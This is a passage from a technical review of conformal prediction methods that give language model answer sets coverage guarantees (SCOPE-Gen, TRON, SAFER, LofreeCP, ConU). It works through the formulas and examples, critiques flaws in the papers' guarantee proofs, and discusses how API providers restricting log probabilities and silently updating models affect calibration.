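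Kladny and colleagues compared the methods with 600 calibration questions, α = 0.3 and a cap of 20, and repeated each experiment 300 times. In the table, CLM stands for Conformal Language Modeling.

| Task | Checks per calibration question, CLM | Checks, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, CLM | Set size, SCOPE-Gen | Rejected calibrations, CLM | Rejected calibrations, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
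| News summaries | 20 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| X-ray reports | 20 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 | 24.0% | 20.3% |

Lowering the cap is a poor way to reduce the number of checks in Conformal Language Modeling. Lowering it to 10 raised the share of rejected calibrations on X-ray reports from 24.0% to 81.7%.

The set sizes in the table are not quite comparable, because SCOPE-Gen offers only a marginal guarantee, while Conformal Language Modeling offers a high-probability one, which is stronger. Kladny and colleagues show that a high-probability guarantee with miss rate α′ and failure probability δ implies a marginal one at level α′ + δ − α′δ. To reach a marginal miss rate of 30% with δ = 0.05, Conformal Language Modeling has to run at α′ = 26.3%. Kladny and colleagues searched for the most favourable combination of α′ and δ, but Conformal Language Modeling's sets are still larger partly because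 of its stronger guarantee.

Both methods draw ordinary samples and discard some afterwards. Work from 2026 on posterior sampling instead builds the calibration into generation. It calibrates a high-scoring region of possible outputs, then samples approximately from the model's distribution restricted to that region. In tests on writing biographies and solving mathematical problems, this gave the same guarantees as methods that cut false claims out of finished text, and the outputs were more useful.

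### Predicting the budget from the question: Generative Prediction Sets

If each sample were independently correct with a known probability p, all k samples would fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so keeping this at or below α would take ⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉ samples. Quach and colleagues mention this calculation as a toy example. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) turn it into a method called Generative Prediction Sets in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*.

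A small model, trained on questions set aside for the purpose, predicts p from the question alone. At α = 0.1, a predicted p of 0.5 gives 4 samples and a predicted p of 0.1 gives 22. These predictions may be wrong, so calibration adds a correction. For each calibration question, let K be the position of the first correct sample, or M+1 if none of the first M samples is correct, where M is the cap. The nonconformity score is the number of samples by which K exceeds the predicted number, or 0 if it doesn't. Split conformal prediction computes a threshold from these scores, and this threshold is the correction added to every predicted number. With a correction of 2 and a cap of 25, the two questions above get 6 and 24 samples. A question with a predicted p of 0.08 would need 28 + 2 = 30, which is above the cap, so the method declines it.

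This makes it possible to decline individual questions, whereas Conformal Language Modeling produces sets for the whole task or none at all. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini found no correct answer in 25 samples for about 15% of questions. Conformal Language Modeling produced no sets for α below 0.2 and succeeded in every run only once α reached 0.25. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute this to its rejection rules, which sometimes discard correct answers. At α near 0.1, Generative Prediction Sets still gave at least 45% of all questions a set containing a correct answer on each of MATH, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The comparison adjusted α to give both methods the same high-probability guarantee.

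The coverage guarantee, however, is marginal and counts a declined question as covered, as if the user had received every possible answer. It therefore limits the number of sets without a correct answer as a share of all questions, including declined ones. If α = 0.1 and the method answers 60% of questions, as many as one in six of the sets it returns could lack a correct answer.

The prediction can use the probability of the prompt or the model's internal activations. GPT-4o-mini does not expose its activations, so Shahrokhi and colleagues fed the prompts to a much smaller open model, Phi-2, and used its activations instead. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, would also work. The size of the training set matters too, as the activation-based predictor lost its advantage on MBPP, a programming benchmark with only 150 training examples. If none of these inputs is available,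 the method can use a constant prediction, which gives every question the same budget.

### One budget for every question: TRON

TRON uses a single sampling budget from the start. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Sample then Identify* for models that answer questions about videos, but it works for any model that can answer repeatedly and needs only the text of the answers. For each of the n calibration questions, let rᵢ be the number of samples up to and including the first correct one. The sampling budget r̂ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these numbers. With 19 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest, so if the two largest are 9 and 14, every new question gets 9 samples.

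The split conformal prediction argument applies unchanged, with the number of samples needed as the nonconformity score. This gives a marginal guarantee that the probability of a new question needing more than r̂ samples is at most α.

In the second step, TRON filters the samples. It groups them by meaning, using two-way entailment, and scores each answer as one minus its group's share of the samples. It then uses the scores of correct answers to calibrate a threshold at a second level β. With a threshold of 0.8, TRON keeps an answer only if its group makes up at least a fifth of the samples.

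The joint limit follows from two ways to miss. Let f be the probability that no sampled answer is correct, and g the probability that the filter removes every correct answer when there was at least one. Then

P(miss) = f + (1−f)g = 1 − (1−f)(1−g).

This increases with both f and g. If f ≤ α and g ≤ β, it is therefore at most

1 − (1−α)(1−β) = α + β − αβ.

With α = β = 0.1, the limit is 19%, slightly below the sum of 20%, because the filter can cause a new miss only when sampling has succeeded. The equation in the main text of the TRON paper leaves out the weight (1−f), but the proof in the appendix includes it.

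At these levels, four open models missed on 17.7% to 18.1% of questions from Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos, with average sets of 2.2 to 2.8 distinct answers. GPT-4o-mini's sets averaged 1.14 answers. Replacing the frequency score with one that also gives an answer credit for similar answers in the sample reduced one model's average set from 2.70 to 2.42. With the frequency score and Gemini-1.5-Pro, the miss rate among sets of one size reached 20.7%, above the 19% limit. A marginal guarantee allows this.

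Wang and colleagues also compared TRON's filter with a standard method that uses token probabilities, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with LLaMA-3-8B. The standard method's sets averaged 2.93 options, compared with 3.06 for TRON with 5 samples and 2.76 with 20. But they kept only questions for which at least one of five samples was correct, so the result is little evidence about questions that the model rarely gets right.

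TRON has a similar restriction, since its calibration requires a correct sample for every calibration question. In practice, users have to cap the number of samples, and if they then drop the questions without a correct answer, the remaining ones are easier than those the system will face. If a share h of all questions gets no correct answer within the cap, calibrating at level α on the rest allows an overall failure rate of up to h + (1−h)α. With α = 0.03, h = 3.1% is enough to double the permitted rate to 6%.

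### A bound at every budget: SAFER

In *SAFER*, Wang and colleagues keep these questions in the calibration set. They draw up to M answers per calibration question. For each budget s from 1 to M, they count the questions with no correct answer among the first s samples and use that count to compute U(s), the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate. They choose the smallest s with U(s) ≤ α as the sampling budget. If even U(M) is above α, SAFER abstains from the task at that risk level. Otherwise, for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets, the true failure rate at the chosen budget is at most α.

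SAFER can search over many budgets with a Clopper–Pearson bound without the usual correction for multiple testing, although its proof treats only a fixed budget. The first s+1 samples include the first s, so a larger budget never increases the number of calibration failures or the true failure rate. Let s* be the largest budget whose true failure rate exceeds α. SAFER can choose a budget whose failure rate is too high only if U(s*) ≤ α, which has probability at most δ. The first stage chooses the same budget as First-K tested from the cap downwards, because U(s) is at most α exactly when the binomial p-value is at most δ.

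Wang and colleagues compared SAFER with TRON on TriviaQA and CoQA, using five open models and keeping the test questions for which all M samples were wrong. At α = 0.03 on TriviaQA, TRON's error rate with OpenChat-3.5 exceeded 0.06, while SAFER stayed within the limit wherever it accepted the task. This shows what happens when TRON's assumption fails, but not that fixing it requires a Clopper–Pearson bound. One could instead keep TRON's quantile and give failed questions an infinite score, as SCOPE-Gen does. That would restore the marginal guarantee, and an infinite quantile would mean that the level can't be achieved.

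The Clopper–Pearson bound adds the high-probability guarantee but requires more samples. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the quantile allows a budget with up to 49 failures, while SAFER at δ = 0.05 allows at most 38.

A higher cap on samples makes more risk levels attainable, but with diminishing returns. On CoQA, Qwen2.5-7B produced no correct answer for 37.2% of questions with one sample and about 22.3% with 19, by which point the rate had nearly stopped falling. So with this model and a similar cap, SAFER would have to reject an α of 20% on CoQA.

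### SAFER's filter

In its second stage, SAFER keeps only the calibration questions that have at least one correct answer within the chosen budget. It then uses conformal risk control to find the strictest uncertainty threshold at which the rate of questions losing all their correct answers is at most β. On new questions, it discards every answer above this threshold.

The default uncertainty score requires token probabilities because it is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens. A low score means a probable answer. Unlike the quality score of Quach and colleagues, this score is not adjusted for length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer scores 0.45 and a six-token answer scores 1.34, so the filter tends to remove longer wordings of the same answer.

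On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, filtering reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, but the permitted miss rate rose from 5% to 14.5%, and the measured rate was 13.2%. The comparison with 7.9 overstates the filter's benefit, because a user who can accept a 14.5% miss rate could instead set α to 0.145 and skip the filter, which would also give a budget below 7.9 and save model calls.

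For models that return only text, Wang and colleagues replace the token probabilities with a frequency score, which is one minus the share of samples that have the same meaning as the answer. They tested this version with GPT-4o-mini on CoQA, where a single answer failed on 29.6% of questions. With α = 0.25, sampling reduced this to 22.9%. The table gives the miss rate after filtering for β from 0.05 to 0.4.

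| β | Joint limit | Average miss rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 28.8% to 40.0% | 22.9% | 1.7 points |
| 0.25 | 43.8% | 26.7% | 8.3 points |
| 0.30 | 47.5% | 39.0% | 11.2 points |
| 0.35 | 51.3% | 46.9% | 8.5 points |
| 0.40 | 55.0% | 52.4% | 3.8 points |

The filter caused no additional misses up to β = 0.2, and then the miss rate jumped. A frequency from a small number of samples takes only a few values, so many questions share the same score, and the threshold has to keep or remove all of them together. The averages stay within the limits, but the filter may do very little at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues don't report set sizes for this test.

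### Does SAFER's final claim hold?

SAFER's final claim is that

P(miss rate given the calibration set ≤ α + β − αβ) ≥ 1−δ.

Slides by Wang and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 conference repeat it. The first stage has a high-probability guarantee, but the filter relies on conformal risk control, which keeps the miss rate under β only on average over calibration sets. The proof combines this average with the first stage's bound and attaches "with probability at least 1−δ" to the result. This step is invalid because a particular calibration set can give a filter whose miss rate is above β.

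A simple case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a model's first answer is always correct, and the user has 1,000 calibration questions and sets α = 0.003, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. There are no failures, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.2991%, which is below α, and the budget is one sample. A miss can occur only if the filter discards the correct answer. The filter's threshold is the 901st smallest score, and if the scores are continuous, the miss rate over future questions follows a Beta(100, 901) distribution, with a mean of 9.99%. The miss rate exceeds the joint limit of 10.27% for about 37% of calibration sets, although the claim is that this happens for at most 5% of them.

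At more usual settings, the first stage offers some protection. When α is 5%, it accepts only 38 failures in 1,000, so the true failure rate tends to be below 5%, which leaves the filter some margin. The published results suggest that this margin isn't enough. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA, at α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the average miss rate was 13.75% with a standard deviation of 1.55 points, against a limit of 14.5%. The limit is only half a standard deviation above the average, so about three runs in ten would exceed it if the results follow a bell curve. Around half of the variance is noise from the 1,000 test questions. Without that noise, roughly a quarter of calibration sets would still lead to miss rates above the limit. With GPT-4o-mini at β = 0.35, the limit is also about half a standard deviation above the average.

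A smaller problem is that SAFER chooses its budget and its filter with the same calibration questions, so the questions that calibrate the filter are no longer fully exchangeable with a new one. This makes even the filter's marginal (average) guarantee only approximate, though the effect is probably slight with 1,000 questions. Using separate calibration sets for the two stages, as SCOPE-Gen does, would make the marginal guarantee valid.

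To get the high-probability guarantee, a user can choose the budget and filter threshold on one set of questions, then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the final answer sets on a second set of questions. With 1,000 questions in the second set and δ = 0.05, a 14.5% limit on the miss rate allows at most 126 misses. OpenChat-3.5's average miss rate would give about 138, so β would have to be lower than 0.1, and the filter would remove fewer answers.

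## Scoring answers from text alone: LofreeCP

SAFER's default filter and the versions of Conformal Language Modeling that did best on trivia questions rank answers by their token probabilities. In late 2026, the newest models from the leading providers mostly return text without these probabilities. LofreeCP (logit-free conformal prediction), which Su and colleagues designed in 2024, needs only the text. It scores each answer from a few dozen repeated samples.

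### What the leading interfaces return

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model does not support log probabilities or custom values of temperature and top_p. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and top_p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. The November entry for the next version, GPT-6.2, lists no change to these limits.

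Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to call Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. The compatibility layer ignores requests for log probabilities and caps the temperature at 1, the only value that works with Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users of the company's current top models to leave out temperature and top_p.

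Google used to give developers more access to its models' probabilities and settings. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In a later post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning them. Another developer got none from Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google also tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, may be less restrictive, since Neon, a cloud company that passes requests on to Google, lists temperature as a supported setting.

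Repeated sampling is still possible, but each answer needs a separate request on Gemini 3 and later models and through Anthropic's compatibility route. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A question with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, costs about 1.3 cents. Sampling thirty answers costs about 38 cents per question, or about $384 for 1,000 calibration questions. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still read its probabilities and may not need a text-only score.

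### Three quantities from repeated answers

For each question x, the user draws m answers and counts how often each distinct answer appears. Su and colleagues compute three quantities from them:

- The frequency F(y) is the share of the m samples that are answer y.
- The normalised entropy H(x) = −Σ F(y) ln F(y) / ln m, summed over the distinct answers, measures how much the answers vary. It is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if all of them differ.
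- The similarity S(y) compares y with the most frequent answer. It is the cosine similarity between their vectors, which come from FastText, an older model that represents words as lists of numbers.

The nonconformity score combines them with two weights, λ₁ and λ₂:

N(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁H(x) − λ₂S(y).

An answer therefore looks more plausible if the model gives it often, if the model's answers to that question vary little, and if the answer resembles the most frequent one.

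Suppose ten samples for the *Frankenstein* question split 5, 2, 2, 1. The normalised entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) / ln 10 = 1.22/2.30 = 0.53.

With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2, and with invented similarities, the scores are:

| Answer | Count | Similarity to "Mary Shelley" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 5 | left out | −0.235 |
| Percy Shelley | 2 | 0.8 | −0.095 |
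| Bram Stoker | 2 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Lord Byron | 1 | 0.4 | 0.085 |

"Percy Shelley" and "Bram Stoker" are equally frequent, so any threshold on frequency alone keeps both or neither. Adding similarity breaks the tie, and a threshold of −0.05 then keeps only the two Shelleys. Both tied answers are wrong, so the only gain here is a smaller set. The similarity term helps coverage when the most frequent answer is wrong but close to the correct one. If the model had generated "Percy Shelley" five times, for example, similarity would have favoured "Mary Shelley" over "Bram Stoker". The term hurts coverage when the correct answer is very different from the most frequent one.

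Su and colleagues omit the similarity term for the most frequent answer because it would compare that answer with itself. A less frequent answer can then score better. At λ₂ = 0.5, "Percy Shelley" would score −0.335 and "Mary Shelley", the most frequent answer, −0.235. Lower scores are better, so a set could include "Percy Shelley" but not "Mary Shelley". The paper's pseudocode avoids this problem by applying the term to every answer, which gives the most frequent answer a similarity of 1.

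Entropy is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't change their order. It moves all their scores up or down by the same amount relative to the threshold, which is the same for all questions. For example, suppose λ₁ is again 0.5, similarity is ignored and the threshold is 0. If ten samples split 8 and 2 between two answers, the entropy is 0.22 and the rarer answer scores −0.09, so both answers enter the set. If the samples split evenly between five answers, the entropy is 0.70 and every answer scores 0.15, so the set is empty.

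The entropy term gives more uncertain questions smaller sets. Su and colleagues found that the share of questions without a correct sample rises with entropy, so adding answers to these sets is less likely to include a correct one. The term reduces the average set size partly by covering hard questions less often, which a marginal guarantee allows.

### Why ties make the sets larger

The ties in frequency that made SAFER's miss rate jump can also force a user to accept larger sets. Suppose the correct answer appears in at least three of ten samples for 76% of calibration questions, and in exactly two for another 10%. A user who wants 80% coverage then has to include every answer that appears twice, which raises coverage to 86%.

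Su and colleagues compared the full score with frequency alone and with versions that left out either entropy or similarity, using TriviaQA with 20 samples per question. Frequency alone gave the largest sets and the most excess coverage at every error level. At a permitted error of 20%, the full score's sets averaged 4.27 answers, about a third fewer than the nearly 6.5 for frequency alone. Adding just entropy or just similarity to frequency also helped, but less than adding both.

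This comparison probably overstates how much information the two terms provide. Part of the reduction comes from removing excess coverage, which any tie-breaker does. Adding a tiny random number to each frequency would bring coverage down to its target without helping to identify the right answers. A comparison with random tie-breaking would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

### Why 30 samples can be enough

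Su and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 takes 9,604 samples, which would cost about $123 per question at the prices above. This is the worst case, because the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error, √(p(1−p)/m) for m samples, is largest when the answer's probability p is 0.5. An answer with a probability of 0.1 needs about 3,460 samples for the same margin, which is still far too many. With 30 samples, the margin at p = 0.5 is about 18 percentage points.

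The coverage guarantee holds even with such a crude estimate because the rank argument works with any score, as long as every question gets the same number of samples at the same temperature. The guarantee no longer holds if the user calibrates with 30 samples per question and then draws only 10 for new questions to save money.

Noise does reduce efficiency, because it sometimes ranks answers in the wrong order. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the less likely one appears more often in about 18% of sets of ten samples and about 9% of sets of 30. Su and colleagues also checked that frequency tracks probability. They drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama-2-7B and found that the model's average probability for an answer rose steadily with the answer's frequency.

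### Choosing the weights

Su and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. Their sample of 10,000 TriviaQA questions therefore gave 5,000 for calibration and 2,500 for each of the other two. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample m answers to each calibration question and score the correct one, giving it an infinite score if it never appeared.
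2. Compute the conformal threshold for every pair of weights. Each weight runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which makes 41 × 41 = 1,681 pairs.
3. Apply each pair, with its threshold, to the validation questions and keep the best pair.
4. Use that pair and its threshold on new questions.

For weights fixed in advance, the split conformal argument gives the usual marginal guarantee. Here the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the chosen pair of weights depends on thresholds computed from the calibration set. If the best pair is the one with the smallest sets, the search tends to pick pairs whose thresholds are too low by chance. The paper's proof shows only that the sets grow as α falls, then invokes the general coverage theorem, without addressing this selection effect.

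In practice, the damage seems negligible with thousands of calibration questions. Average coverage was at or slightly above its target in every test with the four models. With a few hundred questions, it would be safer to choose the weights on the validation questions, then compute a single threshold on the calibration set. This restores the guarantee and requires nothing extra.

### Results against likelihood-based methods

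The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, WizardLM-v1.2 and Vicuna-v1.5, all open models from 2023. Su and colleagues treated the models as if they returned only text, in order to compare LofreeCP with methods that use the same models' probabilities. They marked answers by exact match and averaged each result over 50 trials. Besides TriviaQA, they used WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

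The table gives average set sizes with Llama-2-13B for LofreeCP, Conformal Language Modeling as a baseline, and split conformal prediction using the probability of the whole answer. All three had nearly the same coverage, so their set sizes can be compared.

| Benchmark | Permitted error | LofreeCP | Conformal Language Modeling | Split conformal with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
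| TriviaQA | 25% | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 40% | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| WebQuestions | 45% | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.02 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

LofreeCP wins in six of the seven rows, often narrowly, which is a good result for a method that has less access to the model. It loses at the strictest level on WebQuestions, where its sets are 17% larger than those of Conformal Language Modeling. The same pattern appeared with WizardLM on TriviaQA, where LofreeCP's sets averaged 4.07 answers against 3.01 at a permitted error of 25%, but 1.92 against 2.20 at 30%.

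The likely reason is that a strict error target lowers the threshold enough to admit answers that appeared only once or twice. Frequency barely distinguishes between these answers, while token probabilities can still separate the plausible ones from the implausible ones. On WebQuestions, tightening the permitted error from 40% to 35% doubled the size of LofreeCP's sets. This is a weakness because users who want prediction sets usually want low error rates.

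Su and colleagues also tested TriviaQA at permitted error rates of 35%, 40% and 45%. LofreeCP's sets were again the smallest, averaging 0.90, 0.75 and 0.66 answers. These results mean less because the most frequent answer alone was correct for 66.5% of questions, so a user who accepts a 35% error rate needs no prediction set. An average below one also means that some sets are empty, and at 0.66, at least 34% of questions got no answer.

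The paper's second measure, size-stratified coverage, is the coverage of the worst group when the sets are grouped by size. LofreeCP did well on it, even where its sets were larger. With a permitted error of 35% on WebQuestions, its worst group had 61.1% coverage, against 50.5% for Conformal Language Modeling. But the measure excludes empty sets and any group with no more than a tenth of the test questions. With a permitted error of 45% on TriviaQA, LofreeCP's worst group had 84.1% coverage while overall coverage was 55.2%, which is possible only because the measure excludes empty sets.

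On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, LofreeCP gave the smallest sets in nine of the 16 subjects tested and tied for the smallest in three, with 20 samples and a permitted error of 20%. Its sets were slightly larger in some business subjects, such as public relations. Su and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-13B's probabilities are better calibrated in those subjects, which would leave less for a text-only score to improve.

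The LofreeCP experiments included no proprietary models because of the cost. The TRON and SAFER experiments did use frequency scores with GPT-4o-mini, but without LofreeCP's entropy and similarity terms, so they don't establish whether its advantage carries over to proprietary models. It may not, because stronger models tend to give the same answer more often across samples. When all m samples agree, the frequency is 1, the entropy is 0 and the formula adds no similarity term. Every such answer therefore scores −1, and the two extra terms can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

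### Sample count and temperature

Su and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 40 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B. More samples generally gave smaller sets, especially when the permitted error was low. At a permitted error of 20%, however, 15 samples did worse than 10. Su and colleagues attribute this to extra randomness in the answers without enough samples to rank them reliably. More samples also make failed sampling rarer, so better frequency estimates don't account for all of the improvement.

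They also tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The sets were smallest at 0.75 and generally grew as the temperature rose above that. They were also larger at 0.5, probably because the model's answers varied too little. The effect was again strongest when the permitted error rate was low.

Users of recent Claude models or GPT-6 Astra can't make this adjustment. The fixed setting doesn't rule out the method, since the main experiments used a temperature of 1, the value that Claude now enforces, but it removes one of the few ways to make the sets smaller. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature without returning an error, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, so someone who tried to calibrate at several temperatures would unknowingly be comparing repeated runs of the same setting.

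### When the provider changes the model

A threshold is valid only for the model that produced the calibration answers. Users can keep an open-weight model unchanged indefinitely, but an API provider can change its model after calibration. New answers are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers.

This happens even to users who request a specific version. Google (2026) released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software that named the old model kept running but received answers from the new one. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are riskier because Google routinely moves them to newer models. OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest" three times between August and November 2026, and recommends its named models for production use.

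A model can also change in smaller ways while keeping its name. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images and advised affected users to rerun their evaluations. On November 3, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that text from three existing models carries a watermark. Text watermarks usually alter how a model picks tokens, so adding one could change how often each answer appears.

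Even an improvement in the model can reduce coverage. In the *Frankenstein* example, with the same weights and a threshold of −0.05, a new model might be right in all ten samples but spread them evenly over five wordings, such as "Mary Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley". Each wording then has a frequency of 0.2, and the entropy rises to 0.70. The wording chosen as the favourite scores 0.15, and the others, with a similarity of 0.8, score −0.01. All of these scores are above the threshold, so the set is empty even though every sample was correct. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them would prevent this failure.

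More generally, if the change moves the correct answer's score across the threshold for at most 5% of questions, coverage shifts by at most five percentage points. The user can't determine that share from the old calibration data and needs new samples. A simple check is to rerun a fixed list of questions every week and compare the frequencies and entropies with earlier runs. This doesn't require correct answers, but it can detect only a change in the model, not a drop in coverage.

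Checking coverage takes labelled questions. Suppose a user aims for 90% coverage, tests 100 fresh questions and raises an alarm at 16 or more misses. If the true miss rate is still 10%, a false alarm occurs about 4% of the time. The test triggers the alarm 87% of the time if the miss rate has doubled to 20%, but only about 43% of the time if it has risen to 15%. Recalibrating is simpler than collecting new labels because the correct answers to the old calibration questions haven't changed. The user only has to redraw the samples, which takes 30,000 requests for 1,000 questions with 30 samples each.

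## Setting the threshold by correct sampled answers: ConU

ConU, short for conformal uncertainty, counts sampled answers by meaning, unlike LofreeCP, which counts exact wordings. Wang and colleagues designed ConU in 2024 for models that return only text. It sets its threshold from the correct answers that the model produced for the calibration questions, so its guarantee covers only questions for which the model samples at least one correct answer.

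### From ten samples to a set

ConU builds its sets as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each calibration question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Give each answer an uncertainty score, which is lower if its group is large and if it resembles the other groups.
4. Among the samples that the correctness rule accepts, find the one most similar to the reference answer. Its uncertainty is the nonconformity score of that calibration question.
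5. Sort these scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q.
6. For a new question, sample, group and score ten answers in the same way, and keep every answer whose score is at most q.

Let K be the number of groups, F(y) the share of samples in the same group as answer y, and S(y, yₖ) the similarity between y and a member of group k. The uncertainty score is

U(y) = 1 − λF(y) − (1−λ)(1/K) Σₖ S(y, yₖ)F(yₖ).

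Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5. They measure similarity with a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together. They also use this model to judge correctness in ConU, with a similarity threshold of 0.7.

Suppose ten samples for the *Frankenstein* question fall into three groups. Six name Mary Shelley, three name Percy Shelley and one names Lord Byron. Let the similarity be 0.6 between Mary and Percy Shelley, 0.3 between Mary Shelley and Byron, and 0.4 between Percy Shelley and Byron, and treat answers in the same group as identical. For Mary Shelley, the score is

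1 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1)/3 = 0.565.

| Answer | Samples | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 6 | 0.565 |
| Percy Shelley | 3 | 0.733 |
| Lord Byron | 1 | 0.883 |

If this is a calibration question, its nonconformity score is 0.565. If it is a new question and the threshold is 0.75, the set contains nine of the ten samples, which merge into two answers.

The group shares already add up to one, so dividing by K shrinks the similarity term as the number of groups grows. At λ = 0.5, the term can lower a score by at most 0.5/K. Every answer to a question with scattered samples therefore looks more uncertain, and LofreeCP's entropy term has a similar effect. In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues restate the score with an average over all sampled answers instead of over groups. That version gives Mary Shelley 0.49 instead of 0.565, so a user needs to use the same version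 for calibration and filtering.

### The coverage argument, premise by premise

For a new question, let y° be the correct sample closest to the reference answer. The argument has four steps:

1. Such a y° exists.
2. Its score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable.
3. By the usual rank argument, U(y°) ≤ q with probability at least 1−α.
4. Whenever U(y°) ≤ q, the filter keeps y°, so the set contains a correct answer.

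Step 1 requires at least one of the ten samples to be correct. Otherwise the new question has no nonconformity score, and no threshold can put a correct answer into the set.

Step 2 needs exchangeable questions. For sampled answers, this means that each question must be exchangeable together with its reference and its samples (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*). The step fails if the new questions come from a harder subject or if the user samples answers to them at a different temperature. ConU also keeps only the calibration questions that have a correct sample. This selection is harmless for new questions that meet the same condition, but the selected questions are not exchangeable with new questions in general.

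The correctness rule has to be the same in calibration and evaluation. If a user accepts answers with a similarity above 0.5 during calibration but later counts a set as correct only if it contains an answer above 0.7, y° can pass the filter and still count as wrong, so step 4 fails. Calibrating with 0.7 and evaluating with 0.5 is safe for questions with a sample above 0.7, because any answer above 0.7 is also above 0.5.

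Tied scores matter less, because step 3 still holds as long as the filter keeps answers that score exactly q. Two correct samples can also be equally similar to the reference but have different uncertainties. Any fixed rule for choosing between them works if it is the same for calibration and new questions.

### What the guarantee says about all questions

Let h be the share of all questions for which at least one of the ten samples is correct. On these questions ConU guarantees coverage of at least 1−α, and on the others coverage is zero. Overall,

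P(the set contains a correct answer) ≥ h(1−α).

A 90% guarantee therefore amounts to only about 0.9h over all questions, or 72% if h is 80%. To guarantee 90% overall, a user would have to run ConU at α = 1 − 0.9/h, which is 5.3% if h is 95% and impossible if h is below 90%.

The loss can be large even on multiple-choice questions, where the options are known. In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B gave no correct answer in ten samples for about 33% of questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical entrance exams. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on the rest would mean about 60% overall. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, they found that Qwen2.5-32B gave no correct answer in 50 samples for 1.5% of psychology questions and 16.4% of chemistry questions. This would reduce 90% coverage to about 89% in psychology and 75% in chemistry.

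Wang and colleagues defend the premise in an appendix to the ConU paper. They require every calibration question to have a correct sample, so the calibration set has no sampling failures. If the new question is exchangeable with these questions, its expected failure rate is at most 1/(n+1), and they conclude that the premise holds.

This reasoning is circular. Suppose a model fails to sample a correct answer for 200 of 1,000 questions, and the user drops those 200. The remaining 800 contain no failures, so the same reasoning would bound the failure rate on new questions at 1/801, or 0.12%, when the real rate is about 20%. The calibration set has no failures because the user removed them, but new questions have not been filtered this way.

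The paper's limitations section nearly concedes this, saying that real applications still need a criterion to verify whether the model has sampled a correct answer. Later work by some of the same researchers is more direct. *SConU*, which has the same first author, says that assuming a correct answer will always be sampled is infeasible in practice, and *SAFER* (Wang and colleagues) calls the premise unrealistic. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) points out that failed sampling limits similar methods too.

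Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, raise the same objection to ConU and LofreeCP. They tested LofreeCP on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, and its coverage stayed between 64.0% and 64.9% for every target from 68% to 75%, as expected if failed sampling caps coverage at about 65%. To fix this, they add the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model did not produce it, and score all candidates by their token probabilities. That works for measuring a model's uncertainty on a benchmark, but the reference answer to a new question is unknown, so the coverage of about 90% in the COPU experiments would not carry over to real use.

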